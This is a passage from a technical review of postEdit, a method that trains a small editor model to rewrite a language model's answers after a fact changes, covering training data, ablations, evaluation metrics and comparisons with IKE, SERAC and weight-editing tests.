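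Kruthof's results are another reason for caution. When the best system in that study had to write a short plan before revising the manuscript, the share of loosely worded dependent sentences it fixed fell from 70.5% to 55.5%. If the plan omits a span, the model may leave that span unrevised.

The stronger case for separation is that a program can make the changes from a list of spans. Wang and Wu's second model still writes out the whole translation, so only its instructions stop it from altering other words. In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, each operation quotes the exact text to change, and a program checks that this text occurs exactly once in the relevant part of the record. Everything outside the quoted text therefore stays the same. Of 636 medical records, 626 passed the construction and checks. Kai and colleagues built a similar check into one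 of their systems. If the quoted text is missing or appears more than once, the model gets an error message and can try again.

postEdit could work this way. Its editor would output a list of replacements instead of a new answer, and "retain" would simply be an empty list. The quoted spans would need some care. For Maupi, the span would have to be "a French", or the answer would read "a Italian". For CLPython, each mention of "Common Lisp" would need a few neighbouring words to tell it apart from the other. Some changes also have to go together. If a program applied the change of continent for Howard Glacier but rejected the change to the peninsula, it would bring back the contradiction. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people tend to group dependent changes into one self-contained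 edit, while language models scatter them, and they trained a model to group them as people do.

Exact replacement prevents stray changes, but it can't find a span missing from the list. Running the editor again to catch missed spans may make the answer worse. In Wang and Wu's German test, a second round of correction lowered the score for five of the seven models, left one unchanged and raised one by 0.14 points. The damage can build up over many rounds. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that in long editing jobs even leading models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. If an answer depends on two edits, such as one that gives both the head and the location of Penhallow Foods, listing the spans for both and changing them in one pass is therefore probably safer than running the editor twice.

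## Training a separate editor model

An editor has to rewrite an answer when the edit applies and output the retain signal when it doesn't. Song and colleagues trained LLaMA 2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to do both, using examples that two larger models helped write.

### Building the training examples

Training starts with a dataset of edits and questions. Song and colleagues sampled 30,000 questions from the training part of CounterFact: 10,000 direct questions (which largely repeat the wording of the stored edit), 10,000 rephrased questions and 10,000 out-of-scope questions. The out-of-scope questions, like the one about the Eagle Nebula, are hard because they share the edit's relation and old object.

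ChatGPT, the base model, answered every question without seeing the edit. For each in-scope question, GPT-4 then wrote an edited answer based on the edit, the question and ChatGPT's answer. For out-of-scope questions, the editor's training target was "retain". Because GPT-4 is an outside service, a firm would want to avoid sending it private facts when creating the edited answers.

In one record from a version of the data built on zsRE, the edit changes the designer of the video game Too Human from Denis Dyack to Denys de La Tour. ChatGPT answered, "The designer of Too Human is Denis Dyack," and GPT-4 returned the same sentence with the new name. Earlier work, including SERAC and IKE, usually used only the new object as the target, which here would be "Denys de La Tour". An editor trained on such targets would learn to give only the name, however the base model had phrased its answer.

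Song and colleagues then discarded every GPT-4 rewrite that failed either of two automatic checks. The first was an exact-word search, which had to find the new object in the rewrite but not the old one. The second used a model that detects whether one text implies another. The question and rewritten answer together had to imply the new fact but not the old one.

Neither check compares the rewrite with the original answer. If GPT-4 had shortened ChatGPT's two sentences about Howard Glacier to the single word "Europe", the rewrite would probably have passed. The word search also rejects some good rewrites. For example, "Penhallow Foods moved from Leeds to York" states the new fact correctly but contains the old object, so the editor gets no examples that mention the old fact as history.

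The rule for out-of-scope questions also has a gap, because it depends only on the question. The target is "retain" even if ChatGPT's answer mentions the edited fact. In the invented example, a question about food companies in Leeds gets an answer that names Ann Bell, and this rule would train the editor to leave her name in place. CounterFact probably contains few such answers, but an editor intended to correct passing mentions would need training examples of them.

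### What the editor learns

Each example has an input xᵢ, which is the editor's instruction filled in with the edit, the question and the original answer. It also has a target yᵢ, which is either GPT-4's rewrite or "retain". Training minimises the loss

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,<ₜ)

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. P is the probability that the editor gives to token t of the target, given the input and the target's earlier tokens. The loss would be zero if the editor gave every target token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

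In the Too Human example, the first six words of the target repeat the original answer and only the name is new, so much of the editor's training is in copying. But the loss has no separate penalty for needless changes, so the editor can learn to avoid them on in-scope answers only from GPT-4's rewrites.

Song and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter editor with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the model's weight matrices fixed and adds to each one the product of two much thinner matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices, which at the rank they chose, 8, contain about 20 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model's size. They trained for five passes over the data, and ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

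The new fact is always in the input, so the editor can lower its loss much more by learning to use whatever fact it receives than by memorising particular facts, such as who designed a game. It therefore doesn't need retraining for each new fact. Song and colleagues tested the editor on CounterFact edits held out of the training data. They also applied the editor trained on CounterFact and ChatGPT's answers, without further training, to zsRE and to answers from two other base models, PaLM 2 and LLaMA2-70B-chat. It scored higher than IKE and SERAC on both editing and retention each time.

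They also suggest replacing the edit memory by editing new facts into the editor's own weights. This would remove the need to store and retrieve edits. But each new fact would again require changing a model's weights, which risks side effects, although only in a small model that the firm controls.

### Which examples matter

To find out what each ingredient contributes, Song and colleagues changed one at a time, retrained the editor and tested it on CounterFact. All columns of the table except the last give semantic editing scores. The last gives average semantic retention over the three types of question, which measures how close in meaning the rest of the answer stays to the original.

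| Training data | Direct | Rephrased | Out of scope | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 92.5 | 92.1 | 99.4 | 95.91 |
| No direct questions | 91.8 | 91.2 | 99.5 | 96.02 |
| No rephrased questions | 92.0 | 12.9 | 99.8 | 88.66 |
| No out-of-scope questions | 92.2 | 91.5 | 4.7 | 87.86 |
| No filtering | 90.6 | 90.6 | 99.4 | 95.92 |
| ChatGPT writes the targets | 93.2 | 91.8 | 99.4 | 93.13 |

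When trained without rephrased questions, the editor almost never edited answers to questions with new wording. It had probably learned to compare the wording of the question with that of the stored fact. This was enough to get nearly every remaining training example right, because the questions that called for a rewrite, unlike those that called for "retain", largely repeated the stored wording.

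When trained without out-of-scope questions, the editor had no examples of "retain" and changed almost every answer. After the Andromeda edit, it would probably have moved the Eagle Nebula to Andromeda as well. Including these questions in training didn't lower the scores on in-scope ones, so the editor can learn which answers to leave unchanged and still make the edits it should.

Training on direct questions is nearly unnecessary, presumably because an editor that can handle a rephrased question can also handle the original wording. The editor therefore works about as well when trained on 20,000 examples as on 30,000, provided the 20,000 include both rephrased and out-of-scope questions.

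Filtering added 1.9 points on direct questions and 1.5 on rephrased ones. It did not change retention, as expected, because the checks ignore the original answer. The gains may be slightly overstated because Song and colleagues filtered the training data with the same measures they later used to score the editor.

When ChatGPT wrote the targets instead of GPT-4, the average editing score barely changed, but retention fell by 2.78 points. Nearly all of that fall came from in-scope questions, where retention dropped from 93.9 to 90.0 on direct questions and from 94.0 to 89.5 on rephrased ones. Song and colleagues attribute the fall to ChatGPT's coarser edits, which the editor learned to imitate. Those edits passed the filter because they stated the new fact. A check on how much of the original answer survives would be an obvious addition.

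Poor targets can be a bigger problem with longer answers. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects factual errors in several steps, and a smaller model trained on its corrections. Human reviewers of 30 corrected answers found that the system had fixed 67.4% of the false statements but preserved only 60.9% of the true ones. A model trained on such corrections could learn to drop true statements along with false ones.

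### How large the editor needs to be

Song and colleagues also trained editors with 460 million to 13 billion parameters. Editing scores rose quickly up to 1.8 billion parameters and slowly after that, while retention levelled off at about 1.3 billion. A plausible reason is that even a small model can easily copy text, whereas it takes more ability to decide whether an edit applies or to change a detail that only follows from the old fact, as in the Bilbao answer.

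*Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a related task, making targeted changes to LaTeX documents, code and Wikipedia text. A LLaMA model with three billion parameters did little better than one with one billion. Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters did better, which the paper attributes to its stronger ability to follow instructions. A firm choosing an editor may therefore gain more from a better starting model than from a larger one. Every answer must pass through the editor, so a small model also reduces cost and delay.

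### Training or prompting

Instead of training an editor, a firm could prompt a general-purpose model to do the editing. When Song and colleagues used ChatGPT as the editor, it scored 89.73 on direct questions and 87.8 on rephrased ones, only a few points below the trained editor. It scored 70.77 on out-of-scope questions, compared with 99.4 for the trained editor, so its main weakness was changing answers it should have left alone. A trained editor with 460 million parameters performed about as well as ChatGPT, and one with 1.8 billion did better than GPT-4.

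These results are for 2023 models prompted with instructions but no worked examples. Prompted models have become much better since then. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, models had to make a complex change to a document and then reverse it. After one such pair of edits, GPT-4o (2024) scored an average of 45.6 out of 100 for recovering the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) scored 96.8. Nobody appears to have repeated Song and colleagues' comparison using recent models, so the best evidence on whether prompting is now enough comes from related kinds of correction.

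Prompted models have caught up with finetuned ones at correcting news summaries. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did worse than T0, a smaller model finetuned on human corrections. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to edit, and when it did edit, it often changed the content considerably. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, prompted models to find the faulty span in a summary, name the type of error and then rewrite the summary to agree with its article. Prompted Llama 3.3 70B did at least as well as the finetuned T0, scoring 2.67 against 2.25 on one automatic measure of agreement with the article and 0.86 against 0.83 on another.

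Llama still changed more than it needed to, or at least changed different things than people did. Lee and colleagues measured how many words each version shared with a human editor's correction. The unedited faulty summaries scored 0.76, and Llama's corrections scored 0.71. Llama was also unreliable at deciding whether a summary needed correction. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on faulty summaries) was between 0.68 and 0.79, depending on the prompt and the dataset, while guessing would give 0.5.

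The tendency to change correct text is clearer in an experiment by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. They gave correction systems 100 true claims, so the right response was to change nothing. They tested three open models, each with one prompt that relied on the model's own knowledge and another that supplied retrieved documents. A separate model judged only 6% to 30% of the resulting texts equivalent to the original claim.

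Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own system offers a remedy other than training. It also uses prompted models, but it first breaks the text into single statements and estimates from retrieved evidence whether each one is true, then asks a model to fix only the statements that failed. With the same three models, this left between 60% and 87% of the true claims equivalent to the original. So a prompted editor needs a separate way to determine when to edit, and for postEdit this could be a trained scope classifier like those in KEDAS and LightEdit.

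Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also compared this multi-step system with the five-billion-parameter model they had trained on its corrections. They measured the share of statements supported by evidence before and after correction, then divided the improvement by the average of the two shares. Across four evaluating models, the result was between 0.27 and 0.36 for the multi-step system and between 0.08 and 0.25 for the trained model. However, the trained model needs only one call per answer, while the number of calls in the multi-step system grows with the number of statements multiplied by the number of retrieved passages.

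A trained editor can also do badly on work that differs from its training examples. Kai and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter model specialised in correcting Chinese on professional texts containing kinds of language error that were new to it. It scored 27.8 on F1, which combines the share of its corrections that were right with the share of errors it fixed. Qwen3-4B, a general model of the same size with a plain prompt, scored 33.7, and the much larger GLM-4.7 scored 60.1. But the small trained editors in *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* beat a prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash. The one-billion-parameter editor scored about 8% higher on a measure of overlap with the correct text. That test resembled the editors' training, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was a light model from 2024.

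A strong current model with a good prompt can therefore probably rewrite in-scope answers at least as well as postEdit's editor. The case for training an editor now rests more on lower cost and on leaving out-of-scope answers unchanged. It is strongest for a firm whose questions and answers resemble the editor's training examples.

### Training an editor to change less

Grammar correction also requires minimal edits. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that the standard tests penalise a wrong change more than a missed error, and that language models need to be adapted because they tend to improve style as well as correct errors. The paper argues that ordinary finetuning, which postEdit also uses, can keep edits minimal if the data preparation and training schedule are suitable.

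Ordinary finetuning looks worse in experiments on code repair. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to fix Python functions in which they had planted faults. After finetuning on the smallest possible repairs, 93.2% of the model's repairs passed the tests when the kind of fault had appeared in the training data, but only 45.8% passed when it was new. Finetuning also lowered the model's score on a separate benchmark of general coding ability from 32.6% to 17.7%.

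Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many repairs and learns from a score for each, generalised much better. Zhu and colleagues gave a failed repair −0.2 and a working one

r = 0.1 − e

where e is the excess edit distance, the amount of change beyond the smallest repair. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 thus scored lower than a failed one. The trained model passed the tests on 78.2% of the new kinds of fault, with an average excess of only 0.050, and kept its general coding ability. When they rewarded only working code, the excess was 0.189.

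A simpler method also avoided most of the collapse. Zhu and colleagues had the model write eight repairs for each function, kept the ones that worked, and finetuned on the three with the smallest edits. This reached 78.0% on new faults but left an excess of 0.107, about twice that of reinforcement learning. The same idea would be easy to add to postEdit. GPT-4 would write several versions of each answer, and the editor would train on the one that passes both checks with the fewest changes.

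LoRA could learn the restraint too, but it needed a higher rank than the 8 that Song and colleagues used for postEdit. Under reinforcement learning, the excess was 0.112 at rank 8 and 0.051 at rank 64, which is almost the same as when training changed every weight. Postediting a sentence is a different task, so higher ranks may not help there, but they are worth trying.

Reinforcement learning would be harder to set up for prose than for code, because the reward depends on knowing the smallest repair, and nobody knows the smallest correct rewrite of an ordinary answer. Penalising the number of changed words could also discourage changes that the edit requires. An editor that moved Howard Glacier to Europe but left it on the "Antarctic Peninsula" would change fewer words than a correct one, and postEdit's word search, like find-and-replace, would miss the leftover "Antarctic". The reward would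 need to include a check for leftover text that depends on the old fact before it could safely favour smaller edits.

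## Measuring whether a rewrite succeeded

A good rewrite states the new fact, drops the old one and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Song and colleagues measure the change with an editing score and how much of the rest is preserved with a retention score. Each score averages a textual measure, which compares words, and a semantic measure, which uses a small model to compare meanings.

### The four measures

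In these formulas, x is the question, y is the original answer and y′ is the final answer. The old object is o and the new one is o*. The notation 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | In-scope question | Out-of-scope question |
|---|---|---|
| Textual editing | ½·1[y′ contains o*] + ½·1[y′ lacks o] | ½·1[y′ contains o] + ½·1[y′ lacks o*] |
| Semantic editing | ½·1[x and y′ imply the new fact] + ½·1[x and y′ do not imply the old fact] | ½·1[x and y′ imply x and y] + ½·1[x and y′ do not imply the new fact] |
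| Textual retention | ROUGE-1 of y and y′, with o masked in y and o* masked in y′ | ROUGE-1 of y and y′ |
| Semantic retention | Embedding similarity of the same masked texts | Embedding similarity of y and y′ |

The two editing measures are the same checks that filtered the editor's training examples. One of them, textual editing, searches the answer for the two objects. It matches strings of letters rather than whole words, which can cause mistakes. For example, if an edit moved a town from Niger to Nigeria, a correct answer would lose half a point because "nigeria" contains "niger".

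Semantic editing uses an entailment model to judge what the question and final answer together imply. The model needs the question because an answer such as "Europe." states no fact by itself. It can accept "the US" when the edit has "United States", a match the word search would miss.

ROUGE-1 comes from the evaluation of summaries and measures how many single words two texts share:

ROUGE-1 = 2m / (n + n′)

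Here n and n′ are the lengths of the two texts in words, and m is the number of words they have in common. Before the comparison, a program replaces the old object in the original answer and the new object in the final answer with the word "mask", so the required change does not lower the score. Semantic retention makes the same replacement and then compares the two texts' vectors, using the same embedding model as postEdit's retriever.

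Neither score means much alone. For example, if the editor leaves "NGC 6604 belongs to the constellation of Serpens" unchanged after the Andromeda edit, its textual editing score is 0, but its textual retention score is 7/8 because "Serpens" is the only word that doesn't match.

The masking also depends on the original answer containing the old object. Song and colleagues tested only in-scope questions whose original answers contained it, but in ordinary use an answer may not. If the edit replaces Raj Mehta with Eva Costa but the base model answers "Ann Bell", there is nothing to mask in the original answer, and a correct rewrite gets a lower retention score because it removes Bell's name.

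Answers to out-of-scope questions should not change, so the editing rules are reversed and no masks are used. After the Andromeda edit, the answer about the Eagle Nebula should still contain "Serpens" and should not contain "Andromeda". If the editor sends the retain signal, both retention measures are 1.

These rules give the wrong result when an out-of-scope answer mentions the edited fact in passing. In the invented example about food companies in Leeds, an editor that correctly changed "run by Ann Bell" to "run by Raj Mehta" would get 0 for textual editing, while one that left the outdated name would get 1.

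### Scoring three rewrites of one answer

The Howard Glacier answer illustrates the textual measures on a rewrite with more than one dependent span. The figures below are new calculations using Song and colleagues' formulas, not results from their paper. ChatGPT's original answer was "of Antarctica. Specifically, it is located in the northern part of the Antarctic Peninsula." It has 14 words, including both uses of "of" and "the".

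| Final answer | Textual editing | Words in common | Textual retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of Europe. Specifically, it is located in the northern part of the continent." | 1 | 12 | 24/27, about 0.89 |
| "Europe." | 1 | 1 | 2/15, about 0.13 |
| "of Europe. Specifically, it is located in the northern part of the Antarctic Peninsula." | 1 | 14 | 28/28, or 1 |

The first answer, from postEdit, has 13 words and shares all but "continent" with the 14-word original, so its retention is 2 × 12 / (14 + 13). The second, from IKE, consists only of the mask. The third is an invented faulty rewrite that changes the continent but leaves the glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula.

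The faulty rewrite gets the highest scores. The string "antarctica" doesn't appear in "antarctic peninsula", so textual editing is 1. Once the objects are masked, the rewrite is identical to the original, so textual retention is also 1. The correct rewrite loses points for removing the contradiction. Some ROUGE programs count each distinct word only once, which would change the three retention scores to 20/23, 2/13 and 1 but not their order.

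Semantic retention can't detect the error, because identical masked texts have identical vectors. Semantic editing might detect it, depending on how the entailment model classifies the answer. The faulty answer loses half a point if the model treats "Antarctic Peninsula" as implying that the glacier is in Antarctica. It gets full marks if the classification depends only on the first sentence, and 0 if the model classifies the answer as a whole as supporting only the old fact.

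In other cases the entailment check will probably miss the error. For example, one edit changes where the band I Am Kloot was formed from Manchester to Bilbao. The rewrite "I Am Kloot was formed in Bilbao, England" should get full marks for semantic editing, because it implies the new fact and doesn't imply that the band formed in Manchester. It also scores higher on retention than the correct "Bilbao, Spain", with 1 compared to 14/16, or about 0.88. Neither editing measure covers the country, because the edit doesn't mention one.

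Retention also penalizes every deleted word equally, whether or not it was true and useful. SERAC's answer about the glacier, "of Europe.", is well supported but scores only 4/16, or 0.25.

### How well the scores match human judgement

Song and colleagues compared their measures with human ratings of 300 answers, 100 for each type of question. Raters scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for editing and for retention, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 4. An in-scope answer that kept some of the old knowledge or was logically inconsistent could get only 0.5 for editing. Under that rule, the faulty Howard Glacier rewrite should have lost half a point.

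The table gives the correlations between automatic scores and human marks, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Automatic score | Human mark for the same aspect | Human overall mark |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Retention | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Editing and retention together | – | 0.84 |

The editing score alone poorly predicts what people thought of an answer. Adding the retention score improves the prediction greatly, which is good evidence for measuring both. Averaging the textual and semantic measures of editing helped less. Separately, they had correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 with the human editing score, and their average had a correlation of 0.81.

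The lower correlation between editing scores and overall marks doesn't prove that people care more about retention than about the new fact. If most of the 300 answers stated the new fact, their editing scores would have varied little and could not have explained much of the variation in overall marks. The raters also had to mark retention separately, which may have led them to give it more weight in their overall judgement.

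A high correlation can also hide an uncommon fault. If only a few of the 300 answers contradicted themselves, the automatic scores could have missed all of them and still matched the human marks closely. The scores matched the marks less closely for editing than for retention, which is consistent with the automatic editing score missing some leftovers and contradictions that people noticed.

### The measures used for weight editing

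Tests of weight editing usually report efficacy, generalisation, specificity, fluency and consistency. Fang and colleagues use all five, following the tests of ROME and MEMIT. On CounterFact, the first three compare the probabilities that the edited model gives to the two objects:

- Efficacy is the share of edits for which P(o*) > P(o) on the original prompt.
- Generalisation is the same share on rephrased prompts.
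- Specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the correct object is still more probable than o*.

These correspond roughly to postEdit's editing scores on direct, rephrased and out-of-scope questions, but they don't require the model to write anything. If an edited model gave Andromeda a probability of 2% and Serpens 1%, the edit would count as a success, even though the model would most likely write something else.

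The usual test on zsRE is stricter because it requires the new object to be the model's most probable answer. Many experiments make this easier by using teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the model's earlier predictions then have no effect on later ones. Suppose the correct answer is "Denys de La Tour", with each word as one token, and the edited model would begin with "Denis". It gets the first token wrong, but the test then supplies "Denys", "Denys de" and "Denys de La" in turn. If the model predicts the next token correctly each time, it scores 75%, even though it would have got the name wrong without the supplied tokens.

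Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that edits scoring 96.8% in earlier work succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions. They identify teacher forcing, which reveals the correct answer's content and length to the model during testing, as the most serious cause. When they let models generate freely, with the rest of the test unchanged, every method did worse, and the methods that were already weakest dropped the most. postEdit's scores don't have this problem because they are based on the finished text that a user would see.

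Another weakness of specificity on zsRE is that it evidently counts how many unrelated questions the model answers correctly, so it mixes errors caused by the edit with errors the model already made. In Fang and colleagues' results, Llama 3 scored only 31.9% before any editing. Song and colleagues' out-of-scope retention instead compares each answer with the base model's original answer, so an unchanged answer always gets the full score.

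Searching generated text for the new object, as textual editing does, also causes errors. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked 200 such answers by hand. One prompt was about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and then added that he was born in Rome, which the search counted as correct. False matches became more common when the text was longer than about 30 tokens. With postEdit, the opposite error is also possible, because a longer answer is more likely to mention the old object for a legitimate reason.

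The choice of measure can change which method appears best. Pohl and colleagues tested four editing methods on CounterFact with GPT-J. MEMIT came first when they compared the probabilities of the old and new objects, third when they searched the generated text, and last when each token of the new object had to be the most probable one. Results for postEdit and weight editing are therefore hard to compare unless the same experiment measured both the same way.

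### What "fluency" and "consistency" mean

In weight-editing work, "fluency" is a measure of repetition. The edited model writes a passage, and a program counts how often each two-word and three-word sequence occurs in it. If g(k) is the share of sequences that are of type k, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ g(k) log₂ g(k)

and the fluency score is a weighted average of the entropies for the two lengths. A model that keeps writing "medicine medicine medicine" has few different sequences and a low score. The measure is useful for detecting this kind of breakdown. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3's score fell from 635 to 234 after ordinary finetuning on 2,000 edits.

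The entropy is a poor measure of whether a passage reads well. "NGC 6604 belongs to the constellation of Serpens" has seven two-word sequences and six three-word ones, all different. "Of belongs Serpens NGC the to constellation 6604" has the same number of each, also all different, so it gets the same score. In the original tests of ROME, volunteers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from a restricted form of finetuning, although the two methods had nearly identical entropy scores on GPT-2 XL.

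These tests measure "consistency" by comparing vocabulary. The edited model writes about the subject, and a program compares the model's words with those in Wikipedia text related to the new object, giving more weight to distinctive words. After the Andromeda edit, a passage about NGC 6604 would score well if its vocabulary resembled that of articles about other celestial objects in Andromeda, even if the passage contradicted itself.

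*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales et al., 2024) compared both measures with human ratings of paragraph-length passages. The passages came from an unedited Llama 2 model, the same model after a ROME edit, and the researchers, who wrote as if the edit were true. Entropy had a correlation of −0.57 with how natural the text sounded, so passages with more varied word sequences tended to be rated less natural. This is the opposite of what a fluency measure should show, though the sample had only 72 passages.

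The consistency score had almost no correlation (0.06) with ratings of factual consistency. This may be partly because the raters judged whether older facts about the subject were still true in the passage, while the automatic score is meant to detect signs of the new fact.

Song and colleagues report no direct measure of fluency. Retention can't substitute for one because it measures similarity to the original answer, so an editor that preserves a clumsy answer scores well. An ungrammatical answer can also score higher than a grammatical one. After the edit that makes Marcel Maupi Italian, "Marcel Maupi was a Italian national" matches the masked original perfectly and gets a textual retention of 1, while the grammatical version, with "an", gets 10/12, or about 0.83. If the original answer is fluent and the editor changes little, the result will usually be fluent too, but errors are most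 likely where old and new text meet.

### A better test

A better test would look for contradictions anywhere in the answer, judge fluency directly and include longer answers. Rosati and colleagues' work is a useful example to follow for all three, although they designed it for weight editing and in-context editing.

Their results suggest that a contradiction check should test a passage against specific claims. When they asked people to rate on a seven-point scale whether a passage contradicted itself, the raters agreed no more than by chance. Annotators agreed much more when they were given a passage and a single claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and decided whether the passage supported it, contradicted it or did neither. A standard entailment model matched the annotators' decisions in 65% of cases, and a model finetuned on their annotations did so in 85%. Song and colleagues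 use a standard entailment model, so their check may be less reliable on paragraphs than on the short answers in their tests.

For a rewritten answer, the test could split the text into single statements, as RAC does, and compare each one with the edit and with the other statements. This would catch contradictions such as a glacier in Europe being on the Antarctic Peninsula. The checking model would have to treat the edit as true, or it would mark every false fact in CounterFact as an error. Pohl and colleagues gave their judging models a similar instruction. The checking model would also need some general knowledge, such as where Bilbao is, to recognize "Bilbao, England" as an error.

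A contradiction check would miss the unsupported claim in postEdit's answer that Howard Glacier is in northern Europe, because nothing else in the answer conflicts with it. The test would also have to check whether each new statement follows from the edit or from the original answer.

Large language models could do much of this judging if they are good enough. On the 200 answers that Pohl and colleagues marked by hand, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agreed with the human verdict in 90% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. Exact matching agreed in 88% to 92%, and the much smaller Mistral-7B in only 63% to 76%. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) warns of bias when a judge compares a response of up to 512 tokens with a target of fewer than five. Asking about one statement at a time would reduce that mismatch in length.

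Fluency is harder to judge because people disagree about it. In Rosati and colleagues' survey, agreement on naturalness was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It would probably be easier to show a person or a judging model the original answer and the rewrite, unlabeled, and ask which reads better. This would also avoid blaming the editor for awkward wording that was already in the original.

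Song and colleagues' original answers were short, averaging about 51 on CounterFact and 22 on zsRE, apparently in tokens. Textual retention becomes less sensitive to missing content as answers get longer. If an editor dropped a true 15-word sentence from a 200-word answer and changed nothing else, textual retention would be 370/385, or about 0.96, which is higher than the 0.89 for the correct Howard Glacier rewrite. A test for long answers would need to count the true statements that the rewrite dropped instead of relying on word overlap.

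Short tests also poorly predict the quality of long answers. Rosati and colleagues found that the usual short-answer measures of weight editing correlated at most 0.17 with their ratings of longer text. In their own test, the model writes two articles, one about the edited subject and one about something closely related. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second article might be about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it, and it must not place the tower in Paris. Song and colleagues' rules would treat a question about the park as out of scope and give full marks for leaving Paris in the answer.

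## What the experiments show about accuracy, fluency and consistency

In Song and colleagues' tests on short factual questions, postEdit made the requested change about as reliably as the best competing method and kept far more of the original answer. The evidence for longer text comes from systems that correct factual errors in biographies, explanations and news summaries. These systems fix many errors but can also lose correct content.

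### The main experiment

Song and colleagues used the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, as the base model. They drew 1,500 test questions from CounterFact and another 1,500 from zsRE, each set with 500 direct, 500 rephrased and 500 out-of-scope questions. They compared postEdit with four other methods that work on black-box models:

- The plain prompt gives the base model only the edit and the question.
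- IKE adds its 32 demonstrations to the prompt.
- SERAC sends questions that pass its similarity cutoff to a substitute model. Here the substitute was LLaMA 2-7B, finetuned on the same GPT-4 rewrites as postEdit's editor.
- SERAC (ChatGPT) uses ChatGPT as the substitute.

Each cell below gives the textual score and then the semantic score, averaged over the three types of question.

| Method | CounterFact editing | CounterFact retention | zsRE editing | zsRE retention |
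|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 78.57 / 76.54 | 20.36 / 53.13 | 78.02 / 77.24 | 42.68 / 69.77 |
| IKE | 88.47 / 87.67 | 21.97 / 53.36 | 91.23 / 91.83 | 21.30 / 46.49 |
| SERAC | 92.97 / 92.70 | 56.43 / 75.73 | 97.93 / 96.97 | 78.03 / 90.92 |
| SERAC (ChatGPT) | 93.20 / 93.31 | 48.85 / 69.95 | 94.07 / 94.90 | 68.08 / 84.25 |
| postEdit | 96.97 / 94.67 | 92.65 / 95.91 | 99.00 / 97.20 | 97.30 / 98.53 |

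Song and colleagues' main result is a 20.82% improvement in retention. This is the average of four percentage-point gaps between postEdit and the best competing method: 36.22 and 20.18 on CounterFact, and 19.27 and 7.61 on zsRE. The average gap for editing is only 1.6 points. The smallest editing gap, 0.23 points on zsRE, amounts to three or four questions out of 1,500.

The retention averages understate the difference between postEdit and SERAC on in-scope questions, because both return nearly all out-of-scope answers unchanged. On in-scope CounterFact questions, textual retention was about 89 for postEdit and 37 for SERAC.

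SERAC's substitute model differs from postEdit's editor mainly in that it isn't given the original answer. Both started from the same model and trained on the same rewrites. Using ChatGPT as the substitute lowered textual retention on those questions further, to about 25, even though ChatGPT was also the base model that wrote the original answers.

Part of postEdit's lead arises because retention is measured against the same text the editor starts from. Find-and-replace would have the same advantage. Every in-scope test answer contained the old object, so swapping in the new one would score almost perfectly on textual editing and textual retention. Song and colleagues didn't include this baseline. Their averages show that a trained editor can recognise which answers to change and leave most of the text alone, but they don't show how often it corrects other details that depend on the changed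 fact, which find-and-replace would miss.

### Accuracy on each type of question

The averages also hide a weakness on direct questions. This table gives semantic editing scores, with CounterFact before zsRE in each cell.

| Method | Direct | Rephrased | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 83.1 / 86.5 | 84.6 / 85.0 | 62.0 / 60.3 |
| IKE | 93.2 / 97.7 | 84.5 / 94.7 | 85.3 / 83.1 |
| SERAC | 94.6 / 97.6 | 87.3 / 93.3 | 96.2 / 100 |
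| SERAC (ChatGPT) | 95.3 / 96.2 | 86.0 / 88.5 | 98.6 / 100 |
| postEdit | 92.5 / 96.2 | 92.1 / 95.4 | 99.4 / 100 |

On direct CounterFact questions, postEdit scored below every method except the plain prompt. On zsRE, it scored below IKE and SERAC. SERAC also scored higher than postEdit on textual editing for direct zsRE questions, 98.7 to 98.4.

A bare answer probably passes the semantic test more easily. When the answer to where I Am Kloot formed is just "Bilbao.", the entailment model has little text to misclassify. postEdit's answers keep more text. For the Football Association of Malaysia, its answer was a list containing the Asian Football Confederation and the Avengers, and an entailment model might not classify that list as entailing that the association is affiliated with the Avengers.

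The scores on direct CounterFact questions fit this explanation. postEdit scored higher than SERAC on the word search for the right name, 96.8 to 95.4, but lower on the entailment test, 92.5 to 94.6. Some of its failures on the entailment test may be justified, because a longer answer has more room for a leftover detail that still implies the old fact. Someone would have to read the failed answers to find out how many contain real contradictions.

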